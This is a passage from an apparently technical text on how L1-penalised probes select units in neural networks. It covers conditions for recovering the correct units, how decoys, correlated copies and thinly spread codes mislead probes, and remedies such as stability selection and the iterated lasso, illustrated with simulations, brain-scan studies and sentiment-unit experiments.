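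In *Tuning parameter calibration for ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, Li and Lederer (2016) give a similar theorem that does not require binary variables. If *λ* is large enough to suppress the noise, the probe selects no false units, and it selects all the true ones if their weights exceed a multiple of *λ*. In *A phase transition for finding needles in nonlinear haystacks*, Ma, Sardy and colleagues (2022) warn that choosing *λ* by cross-validation tends to select too many variables.

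In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used data on vitamin production and the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They left six genes intact and shuffled the values of all the others across the samples, so that any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production was accidental. The model chosen by cross-validation still included 14 shuffled genes.

### The irrepresentable condition

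The condition on correlations is the hardest to meet. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call it the irrepresentable condition and analyse it for ordinary regression. Take a false unit *j* and predict its activation from the true units by linear regression, which gives a coefficient *a*ⱼₘ for each true unit *m*. The condition is that, for every false unit *j*,

|Σₘ *a*ⱼₘ sign(*w*ₘ)| < 1,

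where sign(*w*ₘ) is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the true weight. In matrix form this is |*C*₂₁ *C*₁₁⁻¹ sign(*w*₁)| < 1. Here *C*₁₁ contains the correlations among the true units, *C*₂₁ those between the false and the true units, and *w*₁ the true weights. Zhao and Yu proved that if the condition holds with some margin, the probability of recovery approaches 1 as the data grow. If the sum exceeds 1 for any false unit, it does not, whatever the penalty.

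The reason lies in the rule that decides which weights stay at zero. Suppose the data are unlimited and the probe uses only the true units. Each true unit's average product with the prediction error, *c*ₘ, then equals *λ* × sign(*w*ₘ). The part of unit *j* that the true units cannot predict is unrelated to the error, so

*c*ⱼ = Σₘ *a*ⱼₘ *c*ₘ = *λ* Σₘ *a*ⱼₘ sign(*w*ₘ).

Unit *j* can stay at zero only if |*c*ⱼ| is at most *λ*, so the absolute value of the sum must be at most 1. Since *λ* cancels out, changing the penalty does not help.

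Suppose units 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and both have a true weight of 1. Unit 3 is a decoy, with a true weight of zero and a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. The coefficients for predicting the decoy from units 1 and 2 are both 0.6, so they sum to 1.2. A weight of 1 on the decoy can replace a weight of 0.6 on each true unit, which reduces the L1 penalty from 1.2 to 1. The table shows the weights that solve the problem with standardised activations and unlimited data.

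| Penalty *λ* | Weight of units 1 and 2 | Weight of the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The decoy enters first and remains the only selected unit until *λ* falls to 0.7. Below that, the probe selects all three units. It never selects just the true pair for any *λ* above zero. An exact search for the best two units would find the true pair, but a search for the best single unit would return the decoy, which would be the right choice for prediction because it correlates with the outcome more strongly than either true unit does.

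If the true weights were 1 and −1, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the L1 probe would find the true pair. Zhao and Yu simulated both situations with 1,000 examples and a decoy with both coefficients equal to two thirds. With true weights of 2 and 3, the L1 method selected the decoy first and never dropped it, but with −2 and 3 it could recover the true pair. The condition also depends on the signs of the unknown weights, so researchers cannot check it from the activations alone.

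With a single true unit, the condition always holds unless another unit is a perfect copy, so a local code is the favourable case. With more true units, Zhao and Yu guarantee it only if every correlation is below 1/(2*s* − 1), which is 0.33 for two true units and 0.05 for ten. They also tested the condition on 1,000 random correlation matrices per setting. It held in 83 per cent of them with 4 true variables out of 32, in 19.5 per cent with 32 out of 256, and in none with 64 out of 256. These percentages do not apply to a real layer, where the correlations between activations are not random, but the guarantee does weaken as a concept spreads over more units.

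*Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) extends the condition to logistic regression by weighting passage *i* by *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Coordinate descent uses the same formula, but here the probabilities are those of the true model. The weight is largest for ambiguous passages, so two units that correlate weakly over the whole dataset can still cause a failure if they correlate strongly on those passages. The theorem also assumes finite true weights, so the guarantee does not apply if some combination of units separates French from other text perfectly, and probes for easy concepts often come close to perfect separation.

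### Copies and cancelling units

An L2 penalty divides weight equally among identical units, but an L1 penalty leaves the division arbitrary, as the example of four such units showed. The division can then depend on the order of the columns. In a table with only two identical columns, coordinate descent gives all the weight to the one it updates first, and the researcher reports that unit.

Units in a real layer are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause much the same problem. Faletto and Bien (*Cluster Stability Selection*, 2022) studied two variables that measure the same hidden signal, each with a little independent noise, and a third that carries a slightly weaker signal of its own. They proved that with enough data, L1 regression first selects one of the near-copies, each about half the time, and then the weaker variable. Statisticians had long observed this behaviour, but Faletto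 and Bien believe theirs is the first proof.

Superposition creates a further ambiguity because different combinations of concept directions can give the same weight vector. *Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) describes this problem in models that predict brain activity from word embeddings or neural network features. Different combinations of meanings gave identical predictions, so the weights did not determine which meanings a part of the brain responded to.

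A unit that only cancels part of another unit's signal, like the legal-text unit described earlier, can have a large weight even if it is uncorrelated with the concept. Let *y* be 1 for French passages and −1 for others, and let *n* be an unrelated property, such as formality, that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Unit 1 outputs *y* + *n* and unit 2 outputs *n*. Unit 1 alone identifies French with 84 per cent accuracy and unit 2 alone with 50 per cent, which is chance. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves *y*, so together they reach 100 per cent. In ordinary regression without a penalty, their weights are 1 and −1.

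An L1 probe adds these units one at a time. Unit 2's average product with the error is zero until unit 1 has a weight. The formality in unit 1's signal then causes errors that unit 2 can correct, and unit 2 enters with a negative weight when the penalty is weak enough. Unit 2 is a true unit by the statistical definition, so a probe that met every condition for recovery would be sure to select it. Comparing each selected unit's mean activation on French and other passages would show that unit 2 does not respond to French.

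### What happens when the axes rotate

A dense probe without a penalty can adapt to a rotation of the layer without changing its predictions. The same is true of an L2 probe, because rotating the weights to match does not change the length of the weight vector and so leaves the L2 cost the same. (This holds only if the researcher does not standardise the columns again after the rotation.)

Rotating the layer's representation changes the L1 penalty. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71), which have a penalty of 1.41. In a layer of 4,096 units, a weight vector spread evenly over all of them has a penalty √4,096 = 64 times as large as a vector of the same Euclidean length on a single unit. An L1 probe may therefore select one unit before the rotation and hundreds after it, or a few units that only approximate the concept, although the layer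 contains the same information.

### A concept spread thinly over every unit

Now suppose that every unit carries a little information about French. Each unit has a mean activation of 0.2 on French passages and −0.2 on others, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. (If some units shift the other way, we can reverse their signs.) The sum of *k* units has a mean of 0.2*k* or −0.2*k* and a standard deviation of √*k*. A probe that predicts French when the sum is positive is therefore right with probability

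Φ(0.2*k*/√*k*) = Φ(0.2√*k*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The last column of the table shows what happens if the noise in every pair of units has a correlation of 0.04 instead.

| Number of units *k* | Accuracy, independent noise | Accuracy, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 4 | 66% | 65% |
| 25 | 84% | 76% |
| 100 | 98% | 82% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 83% |

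With independent noise, a probe on 100 units is nearly perfect even though it omits 3,996 equally informative units. The ideal probe would give every unit the same weight, 0.4, so there is no small set of true units to recover.

Chance determines which units an L1 probe selects here. With 1,000 passages, half of them French, a unit's measured difference in means is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.06. The largest difference among the 4,096 units will be about 0.6 by chance, and the unit that shows it will be among the first to enter the model. In a new sample, other units will show the largest differences. Two lists of 25 units from independent samples would share, on average, 25 × 25 / 4,096 = 0.15 units, yet the two lists would predict French about equally well in new text.

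Correlated noise could hide this from the researcher. In the last column, accuracy cannot exceed Φ(0.2/√0.04) = Φ(1), or 84 per cent, because adding units does not average out the noise they share. All the units carry the same amount of information, but the later ones mostly repeat the noise of the earlier ones, so accuracy rises quickly up to 25 units and then levels off. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the first 25 units contain most of the concept.

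### What the elastic net changes

The elastic net tends to keep or drop strongly correlated units together, which Zou and Hastie (2005) call the grouping effect in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. This solves the problem of copies, but units that jointly encode a concept need not be strongly correlated. In the thinly spread code with independent noise, French is the only thing that any two units both respond to, so their correlation is 0.04/1.04, or just under 0.04, which is too low for the grouping effect to help much.

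The squared penalty can also make decoys harder to exclude. With an additional L2 penalty of strength *λ*₂, a true unit with weight *w* has an average product with the error of *λ* + *λ*₂*w* instead of *λ*. Consider a decoy with a correlation of 0.45 with each of two uncorrelated true units, both with weight *w*. The L1 penalty alone excludes it, because 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, which is less than 1. With the elastic net, the decoy's product is 0.9(*λ* + *λ*₂*w*), which exceeds *λ* when *λ*₂*w* is more than a ninth of *λ*. The theorems in *Honest variable selection in linear and logistic regression models* (2008) assume a stability condition on the correlations for both the L1 and the combined penalty, so adding the squared term does not remove the need for such a condition.

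### Stability selection

Stability selection, a method from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, tests whether a unit's selection depends on the particular sample. The researcher repeatedly draws a random half of the passages, fits the L1 probe to it, and records which units the probe selects. A unit stays on the final list if the probe selects it in at least a fraction *π* of the draws, with *π* usually between 0.6 and 0.9. About 100 draws are enough in practice.

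The method comes with a limit on errors. If a fit selects *q* of the *d* units on average, the expected number of false units on the final list is at most

*q*² / ((2*π* − 1)*d*).

A false unit has at most a *q*/*d* chance of being selected in one half of the data, so it has at most a (*q*/*d*)² chance of being selected in both of two separate halves. If a unit is selected in a share *π* of the halves, it must be selected in both halves of at least a share 2*π* − 1 of the splits. The probability that a false unit does so is at most (*q*/*d*)²/(2*π* − 1), and adding this up over at most *d* false units gives the bound. With 4,096 units and 50 selections per fit, the bound is 0.76 false units at a threshold of 0.9 and 3.1 at a threshold of 0.6.

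The first step assumes that all false units are equally likely to be selected and that the L1 probe does no worse than random guessing. A false unit that correlates with the true ones can break the first assumption. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated 200 variables, of which two were true and a third correlated with both. When that correlation exceeded 0.5, ordinary L1 regression always included the third variable, so resampling could not remove it. The bound was more reliable when they combined real genetic data with artificial outcomes. With the limit set at 2.5 false selections, the method stayed close to it and found nearly as many true variables as cross-validation.

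Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the randomised lasso to deal with decoys. It also changes each variable's penalty at random in every fit. Suppose that in the example with correlations of 0.6 we double each unit's penalty with probability one half. The decoy stays out if 0.6(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) is at most *λ*₃, where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the penalties on the true units and *λ*₃ is the penalty on the decoy. This happens only when the decoy's penalty doubles and the other two do not both double, which has probability 3/8. With plenty of data and a light penalty, the probe therefore selects the true units almost every time and the decoy 62.5 per cent of the time. A threshold of 0.9 removes the decoy, but 0.6 is too low to do so. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised lasso can recover the true variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails, although their proof still requires a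 weaker condition on the correlations.

Near-copies cause the opposite error. In Faletto and Bien's example, each near-copy appears in about half the fits and the weaker variable in nearly all of them. Any threshold well above one half therefore removes both copies of the stronger signal and keeps the weaker one. In a simulation with ten near-copies of one signal, the copies ranked below many weaker variables. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the probe selects at least one member of a group of correlated variables. The researcher has to know or estimate the groups first, and a thinly spread code has no strongly correlated groups.

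Stability selection would usually return an empty or nearly empty list for such a code, which is reasonable when no unit stands out. The selection shares could still mislead someone who looked at them directly, because the random halves all come from the same dataset. A unit that looks more informative by chance in the full dataset tends to look that way in many of the halves too. In the example with 4,096 equally informative units, if each fit selects the 25 units with the largest differences in means, the unit with the largest difference in the full dataset would appear in roughly half the fits. Agreement between lists from overlapping data is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between lists from independent datasets.

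*Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the assumption of interchangeability by instead bounding the number of variables on the final list that the underlying method would rarely select, without classifying any variable as true or false. This guarantee is easier to justify for a neural network, but it covers only how reproducible the selection is, so a decoy that the L1 probe selects every time counts as a success. Barnard (2026) points out in *RobustModelMaker* that, as with a single L1 fit, a variable left off the list may still be relevant.

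### Penalties that depend on a ranking

*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) aims to stabilise the L1 penalty itself. The method ranks the variables in a way that takes correlations into account, then multiplies the penalty on the variable with rank *r* by 1 − 1/*r*. The top variable has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has nine tenths.

In the decoy example, a good ranking puts the two true units first. Their penalties are then 0 and 0.5*λ*, so the decoy's product with the error is 0.6 × 0.5*λ* = 0.3*λ*. This is below the decoy's penalty of 0.67*λ*, so the decoy is not selected. If we ranked the units by their individual correlation with the outcome, the decoy would come first, have no penalty and always be selected. Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the selection depends on the initial ranking.

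They also distinguish methods that try to keep all the correlated variables that help prediction from those that keep only some to avoid redundancy. Their own method is of the second kind, as is the earlier Independently Interpretable Lasso, which penalizes selecting correlated variables together. Such a method can return the same unit every time and still leave out others that carry the same signal. (Penalties that select whole groups usually require the researcher to specify the groups in advance.) In a thinly spread code, where all the units are equally informative, chance determines the ranking, and the first-ranked unit is not penalized at all.

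## Simulations in which the informative units are known

We don't know which units encode French in a trained language model, so we can't count how many of them a probe has missed. Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, avoided this problem by building small networks in which they knew which units were informative. They study the brain, and they wanted to know which methods of analysing brain scans would find a distributed representation if one existed. The methods they tested included L1 and L2 logistic regression, so the results are also relevant to probes.

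### Ten small networks

Cox and Rogers used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input at its output. They trained it ten times on the same 72 patterns, half from category A and half from category B, changing only the random starting weights. The category served as the concept.

Some input and output units were informative on their own because each was slightly more active on average for one of the categories. The informative hidden units, which connected these inputs to these outputs, encoded the category jointly. Patterns from the same category produced similar activity across the group, but the relationship between a single hidden unit's activity and the category varied across units and training runs. Other units responded to the patterns without encoding the category, and 28 more carried only noise. Cox and Rogers then added random noise to every activation, as a brain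 scanner would.

The simulated units also had positions, because some methods for analyzing brain scans use position. In one layout the informative hidden units were side by side, and in the other they were scattered over four regions and mixed with uninformative units. The connections were the same in both.

Cox and Rogers counted a unit as found if a method selected it in more of the ten networks than chance would explain. For the L1 probe, a unit was selected if its weight was non-zero, and they estimated chance by shuffling the category labels 1,000 times. An L2 probe gives every unit some weight, so for that probe they treated the top quarter of units by absolute weight as selected.

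| Method | Accuracy on new patterns | Independent code | Joint code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing means, one unit at a time | – | Found | Missed in both layouts |
| Separate classifier for each small neighbourhood (best size) | – | Half found | Nearly all found if side by side, missed if scattered |
| L2 probe | 59.2% | Not distinguished from noise | Not distinguished from noise |
| L1 probe | 57.2% | One unit | Two units |
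| Sparse-overlapping-sets lasso | 68.3% | Much of it found | Nearly all found in both layouts |

The L1 and L2 probes predicted about equally well, but both did poorly at identifying the informative units. Units with large L2 weights were no more likely to be informative than units picked at random, which is a problem for ranking units by their weights in a dense probe. Every unit the L1 probe selected was informative, but it left out nearly all the informative units, so a unit's absence from the selection was almost no evidence that it was uninformative.

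The count of three probably understates how well the L1 probe did. A hidden unit's role changes between training runs, so the probe may select different informative units in different networks, none of them often enough to count. In theory, we should expect it to choose arbitrarily among correlated units even within one network. Each L1 probe also had only 72 noisy examples. Finally, Cox and Rogers defined the informative units by how they were wired, so a few of the hidden ones may have carried little information about the category in a particular network.

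### A penalty that pools evidence

The method in the last row uses structured sparsity, meaning a penalty that favours particular arrangements of non-zero weights as well as a small number of them. Rao, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse Overlapping Sets Lasso for Multitask Learning and its Application to fMRI Analysis*, introduced it for cases where several related tasks draw on similar but not identical variables. The researcher first divides the units into overlapping sets. In the simulation each set covered 14 neighbouring positions in all ten networks, or 140 units. The penalty for one set is

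*λ* [(1 − *γ*) Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + *γ* √(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²)],

and the total penalty is the sum over all sets. (A unit that belongs to two sets can divide its weight between them.) At *γ* = 0 this is the ordinary L1 penalty. The second term resembles the squared term of the elastic net, but the square root, taken separately for each set, changes its effect. It makes a few well-used sets cheaper than many sets with one unit each.

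Rao and colleagues illustrate this with ten units in two sets (1 to 5 and 6 to 10) and a penalty that adds the two terms.

| Units used | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of the two roots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 3, 4, 7 | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 7 | 14 | 8.6 | 22.6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 5, 2, 4, 5 | 18 | 8.6 | 26.6 |

The first two rows have the same weights, but the second has a lower penalty because all three units are in one set. In the third row, the units with nonzero weights are also in one set, but they include every unit in that set, so the penalty is higher.

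The penalty pools weak evidence across the units in a set. Under the L1 penalty, the weight of unit *j* stays at zero as long as |*c*ⱼ| is at most *λ*, where *c*ⱼ is the unit's average product with the prediction error. For an empty set that overlaps no other, (1 − *γ*)*λ* is subtracted from each |*c*ⱼ| and negative results are replaced with zero. The set stays empty if the square root of the sum of squares of these values is at most *γλ*. With *λ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, a single unit with *c*ⱼ = 0.8 gives 0.3, which is below 0.5, so its weight stays at zero. Three such units give 0.3 × √3 = 0.52, so the set no longer stays empty, whereas the L1 penalty with *λ* = 1 would have excluded all three. The three units may belong to different networks, so a weak signal that recurs in roughly the same place can be selected even when no single network provides enough evidence for it.

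This help depends on having several networks and a meaningful way to group their units. Someone probing one language model usually has neither. Shuffling the units in a feed-forward layer along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so their order is arbitrary and unit 57 has no special relation to unit 58. Layers or clusters of correlated units could serve as sets, but the method would then favor solutions that fit those sets. In simulations by Rao and colleagues, the penalty did better than a simpler one, which selects whole groups, when only a small share of each active group was informative, and worse when most of the group was.

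### Faces in brain scans

Cox and Rogers then applied the methods to functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Ten people had looked at 30 celebrities, 30 famous places and 30 objects, and the classifier had to distinguish faces from places and objects. The usual view is that face perception depends mainly on a few regions towards the back and underside of the brain.

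The L1 classifier was right on 88.6 per cent of new images and the sparse-overlapping-sets lasso on 86.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the voxels that the L1 classifier selected consistently across people lay close to the accepted face regions, while those selected by the other method were spread over all four lobes.

Cox and Rogers could not choose between the maps on accuracy, so they removed parts of the data. The sparse-overlapping-sets lasso reached 87 per cent accuracy using only voxels outside the accepted face and place regions, compared with 83 per cent using only voxels inside them. Using only the frontal and parietal lobes, it still reached 85.5 per cent. An L1 classifier restricted to those two lobes reached 82.2 per cent using voxels that the whole-brain L1 map had left out, which shows that the omitted voxels were highly informative.

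Removing the face regions also rules out an explanation suggested by the theory of cancelling units, that distant voxels received weight only because they helped to subtract noise from voxels in those regions. The method does not spread every concept over the whole brain. In distinguishing places from other images, it reached 79.3 per cent with voxels concentrated in the accepted place regions.

It is less clear what the distant voxels encode. All the faces were of celebrities, and participants said how much they liked each one. Some of the frontal signal may come from knowing and judging famous people, which would predict the label "face" just as well.

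### Removing the selected units and starting again

The sparse-overlapping-sets lasso also takes a lot of computation. Cox and Rogers estimate that their analyses would have taken years on a single workstation, although a large computing cluster finished them overnight. The iterated lasso takes less computation and needs only one network and no grouping.

1. Fit an L1 probe and measure its accuracy on new examples.
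2. Record the units it selected and remove them from the table.
3. Fit another L1 probe to the remaining units, and continue until accuracy falls to chance.
4. Fit an L2 probe to all the recorded units to estimate their weights.

Li, Long and colleagues used this idea before it had its name, in *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis* (2012). They repeated the selection because a single round tends to return only some of the informative voxels.

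The rate at which accuracy falls indicates how widely the information is spread. If one unit encodes French and no other unit carries any trace of it, the second probe is already at chance. In the thinly spread code with independent noise, a second probe on 25 other units would be about as accurate as the first, and with 4,096 units this could continue for more than 160 rounds. The brain-imaging study *Holographic brain* reports something like both patterns. For pain, repeated sparse regression kept finding new sets of voxels whose accuracy declined only gradually, with no clear border between relevant and irrelevant voxels. In preliminary results, this did not happen for finger tapping.

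However, a slow decline does not prove that the concept is distributed. Suppose a network has one unit for French and fifty others for features correlated with French text, such as accented letters or mentions of Paris. The iterated lasso will select all fifty, because it stops only when no remaining unit predicts the label. The method can also miss a cancelling unit, such as the formality unit in the earlier example, if a previous round removed the unit whose signal it corrects.

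In *Iterated LASSO reveals highly distributed and variable representations of faces, places, and objects*, Li, Colón and colleagues (2025) distinguished faces, places and objects with 98 per cent accuracy in eight people. They found signal in about 8 per cent of cortical voxels, many of them outside the traditional regions. A more recent test, *Are Faces, Places, and Objects Encoded in the Same Locations across Individual Brains?*, found much lower accuracy. It used nested cross-validation, in which the images used to measure accuracy are kept out of every earlier choice, including the selection of voxels. The iterated lasso scored 83.5 per cent in a dataset of eight people and 60.7 per cent in a dataset of 35 scans. A single L1 fit scored 86.4 and 60.9 per cent, so the extra rounds, which found more voxels, did not improve prediction.

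The lower figures are safer to rely on. *A multivariate method to determine the dimensionality of neural representation from population activity* shows how badly selection can mislead when it uses the test data. In a simulated region of 534 voxels, choosing the 15 per cent that best separated the categories made the code look three-dimensional whether it actually had one, two or three dimensions. But the later test supports the broader finding, since the selected voxels again covered all four lobes.

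In two conference presentations, Colón and Rogers (2026) tested whether such scattered selections are real and whether they matter. For *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, they trained classifiers on one scanning session and tested them on another several weeks later. Accuracy was 65.5 per cent when the classifier was tested on the same person but only 42.2 per cent when it was tested on someone else, with chance at 33 per cent. The patterns were therefore stable and largely individual. For *Neural representations of faces are widely distributed and highly individualized*, they used the iterated lasso on 17 people to choose places outside the face regions, then stimulated those places with magnetic pulses. The effects on behaviour resembled those of stimulating established face areas, which is evidence that the brain uses at least some of the voxels the method finds.

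These results don't show how an artificial network encodes faces or French. A voxel in the Cox and Rogers data was roughly 4 millimetres across and averaged over a great many neurons, whereas a unit's activation is an exact number. A map spread over many voxels could therefore come from neurons that are each highly specific. The people in these experiments also saw few images, which tends to make L1 select few voxels, while a researcher probing a language model can collect thousands of passages. Gramfort, Varoquaux and Thirion's warning about brain scans, that the best predictive model may leave out relevant regions, does apply to artificial networks. Refitting without the selected units is an easy way to check for such omissions in either kind of data, and it works equally well on both.

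### Three concepts in two units

In the networks that Cox and Rogers built, the distributed code concerned a single distinction. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues cover the case where many concepts compete for too few units. Each network receives a list of numbers *x*, which stand for the concepts. A number is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct it:

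*h* = *Wx*, and reconstruction = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction of one concept, and the network uses the same directions to read the concepts back out. Because the researchers choose the concepts, they can see from *W* how the network has stored each one.

With five concepts of unequal importance and two hidden units, the number of concepts the network stored depended on how often they occurred. When they were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU at the output, the network never stored more concepts than it had hidden units.

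The smallest case that shows the consequences for a probe has three equally important concepts in two units. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

concept 1: (1, 0), concept 2: (−0.5, 0.87), concept 3: (−0.5, −0.87).

Unit A therefore outputs *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₃, and unit B outputs 0.87*x*₂ − 0.87*x*₃. To read a concept, the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's direction, adds the results and applies the ReLU. In the table, each concept is either fully present or absent, and *b* is zero.

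| Concepts present | Unit A | Unit B | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readings of the other two are −0.5 before the ReLU, which sets them to zero, so the interference has no effect. When two are present, each lowers the other's reading. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this case from an input with no concepts.

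Whether the triangle has the lower error depends on *p*, the probability that each concept is present. Suppose the concepts occur independently. A network that gives concepts 1 and 2 a unit each and always guesses the average for concept 3 has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle has an error of 0.5 when two concepts are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*). In this simplified version, the triangle is better whenever *p* is below one third. At *p* = 0.05, its error is 0.004 and the other network's is 0.048. At *p* = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25.

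Suppose a researcher uses a sparse probe to detect concept 2. A probe that uses both units, with weights (−0.5, 0.87), fails only when all three concepts are present, which at *p* = 0.05 is 0.25 per cent of the occasions on which concept 2 occurs. A probe on unit B alone fails whenever concept 3 is also present, but that is only 5 per cent of those occasions, and it never gives false positives. The researcher would therefore report unit B as the unit for concept 2. A researcher looking for concept 3 would also report unit B, with a negative weight. Unit A would be reported only for concept 1, although setting it to zero reduces the reading of concept 2 from 1 to 0.75 when concept 2 is present alone.

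Even the apparently clean match between concept 1 and unit A is an accident in this network. Since the hidden layer has no nonlinearity, rotating it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. After a 30-degree rotation, only unit B lines up with a single concept, which is concept 3.

Real concepts are not independent, and Elhage and colleagues found that the dependence between concepts affects which ones share a unit. Concepts that never occur together tended to get opposite directions, like concepts 2 and 3 on unit B. Languages could plausibly be represented this way, since a passage in French is seldom also in German. These groupings follow from the data, so separately trained networks may combine the same concepts. Finding a similar "French unit" in several networks would not show that the unit responds only to French.

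When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, the unit axes began to affect how the network represented concepts. They trained networks with ten concepts and five units, 1,000 times for each setting, and examined the best. If each concept was present at least half the time, every unit stood for one concept. With somewhat rarer concepts, the three most important kept their own units, while the next three shared two units in a kind of binary code, much like German, Spanish and French in the two-unit code for languages. Once the concepts were present less than about 4 per cent of the time, each corresponded to a pair of units. So the same method of probing could be right about one concept and misleading about another in the same layer.

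### From small networks to large ones

Knowing which units are informative is most useful for disproving general claims, because one clear failure is enough. The ten autoencoders disprove the assumptions that large weights in a dense probe mark the informative units and that units an L1 probe leaves out are uninformative. In *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space in the human anterior temporal cortex*, Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024) showed a similar problem with a method that compares patterns of similarity instead of training a probe. They simulated 24 measurements, 12 of which carried information about the meanings of 100 words. The method gave a strong result when those 12 only separated living from non-living things, and a less reliable one when they encoded the full structure it was supposed to detect.

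Cox and Rogers arranged the units of their simulated networks in regions, and the sparse-overlapping-sets lasso grouped units by position, so the method's assumptions suited the networks. Its success shows that a distributed code can be recovered given the right grouping, but not that the method would recover one from an unordered layer with thousands of units.

The toy networks have a similar limit. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly peculiar to their set-up. Their networks copy a list of artificial concepts, whereas a language model must work out concepts from text and use them to predict the next word. The arithmetic of interference doesn't depend on a network's size, though. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly call the effect of interference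 on a network's weights a central issue for explaining how a model works in general rather than on one example, but their evidence also comes from toy models.

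## What sparse probes have found in trained networks

In large trained networks, researchers have to judge the units a probe selects by indirect evidence, such as how well the units predict the concept in new text, what else activates them, and how changing them affects the network's output. Most of the main studies date from 2017 to 2023, and their models are small by current standards.

### The sentiment unit

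The best-known result came from work on a different question, whether a network trained only to predict text learns anything useful for other tasks. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model processed text in order and kept a running summary in 4,096 units. They recorded these units at the end of each labelled review and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which worked better than L2 when labels were scarce. On sentences from film reviews, the probe was 91.8 per cent accurate, above the previous record of 90.2.

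The researchers compared how much each unit contributed to the predictions, and one stood out. On full-length film reviews from IMDB, its values formed two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, against 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 units. The researchers took this to suggest that a single number held almost all the sentiment information in the model. They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. At 1 the model produced favourable reviews, and at −1 it produced unfavourable ones, though some of the unfavourable reviews still contained a favourable sentence.

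The steering result is evidence that the network used the unit, but the accuracy figures support less than Radford and colleagues concluded. The gap of 0.58 points shows that the other units add little once the sentiment unit is available, but they could still contain much the same information. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this on the same model by removing the sentiment unit's activations and training a new probe on those of the remaining units. The table shows the percentage of texts each probe classified correctly.

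| Units available to the probe | Film-review sentences (SST) | Short film reviews (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. The unit also captured sentiment less completely in short texts than in IMDB reviews. On film-review sentences, using it alone raised the error rate from 8.2 to 11.5 per cent. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets classified the same sentences more accurately than the sentiment unit did. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but the result shows that much sentiment information lies outside the sentiment unit.

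This doesn't contradict the steering experiment, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the probe's data and did not change the network. A unit that responds to complaints about broken parcels would help a probe predict negative sentiment even if the network never used it to set the tone of a review.

Both studies recorded the units' activations at the end of the text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film-review sentence, the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent, close to chance. The probe had largely learned to recognise the sentiment of the last few words. A probe on each unit's average activation over the whole text was about as accurate with the extra word (89.1 per cent) as without it (88.0 per cent), and it gave large weights to more units. The apparent concentration of sentiment in one unit therefore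 depends partly on when researchers record the activations.

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in more recent language models, one direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment signal across a range of tasks, and that intervening on this direction affects the models' behaviour. Such a direction can combine several units, so a model can represent sentiment along a single direction without having a unit dedicated to it.

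### How many units grammar takes

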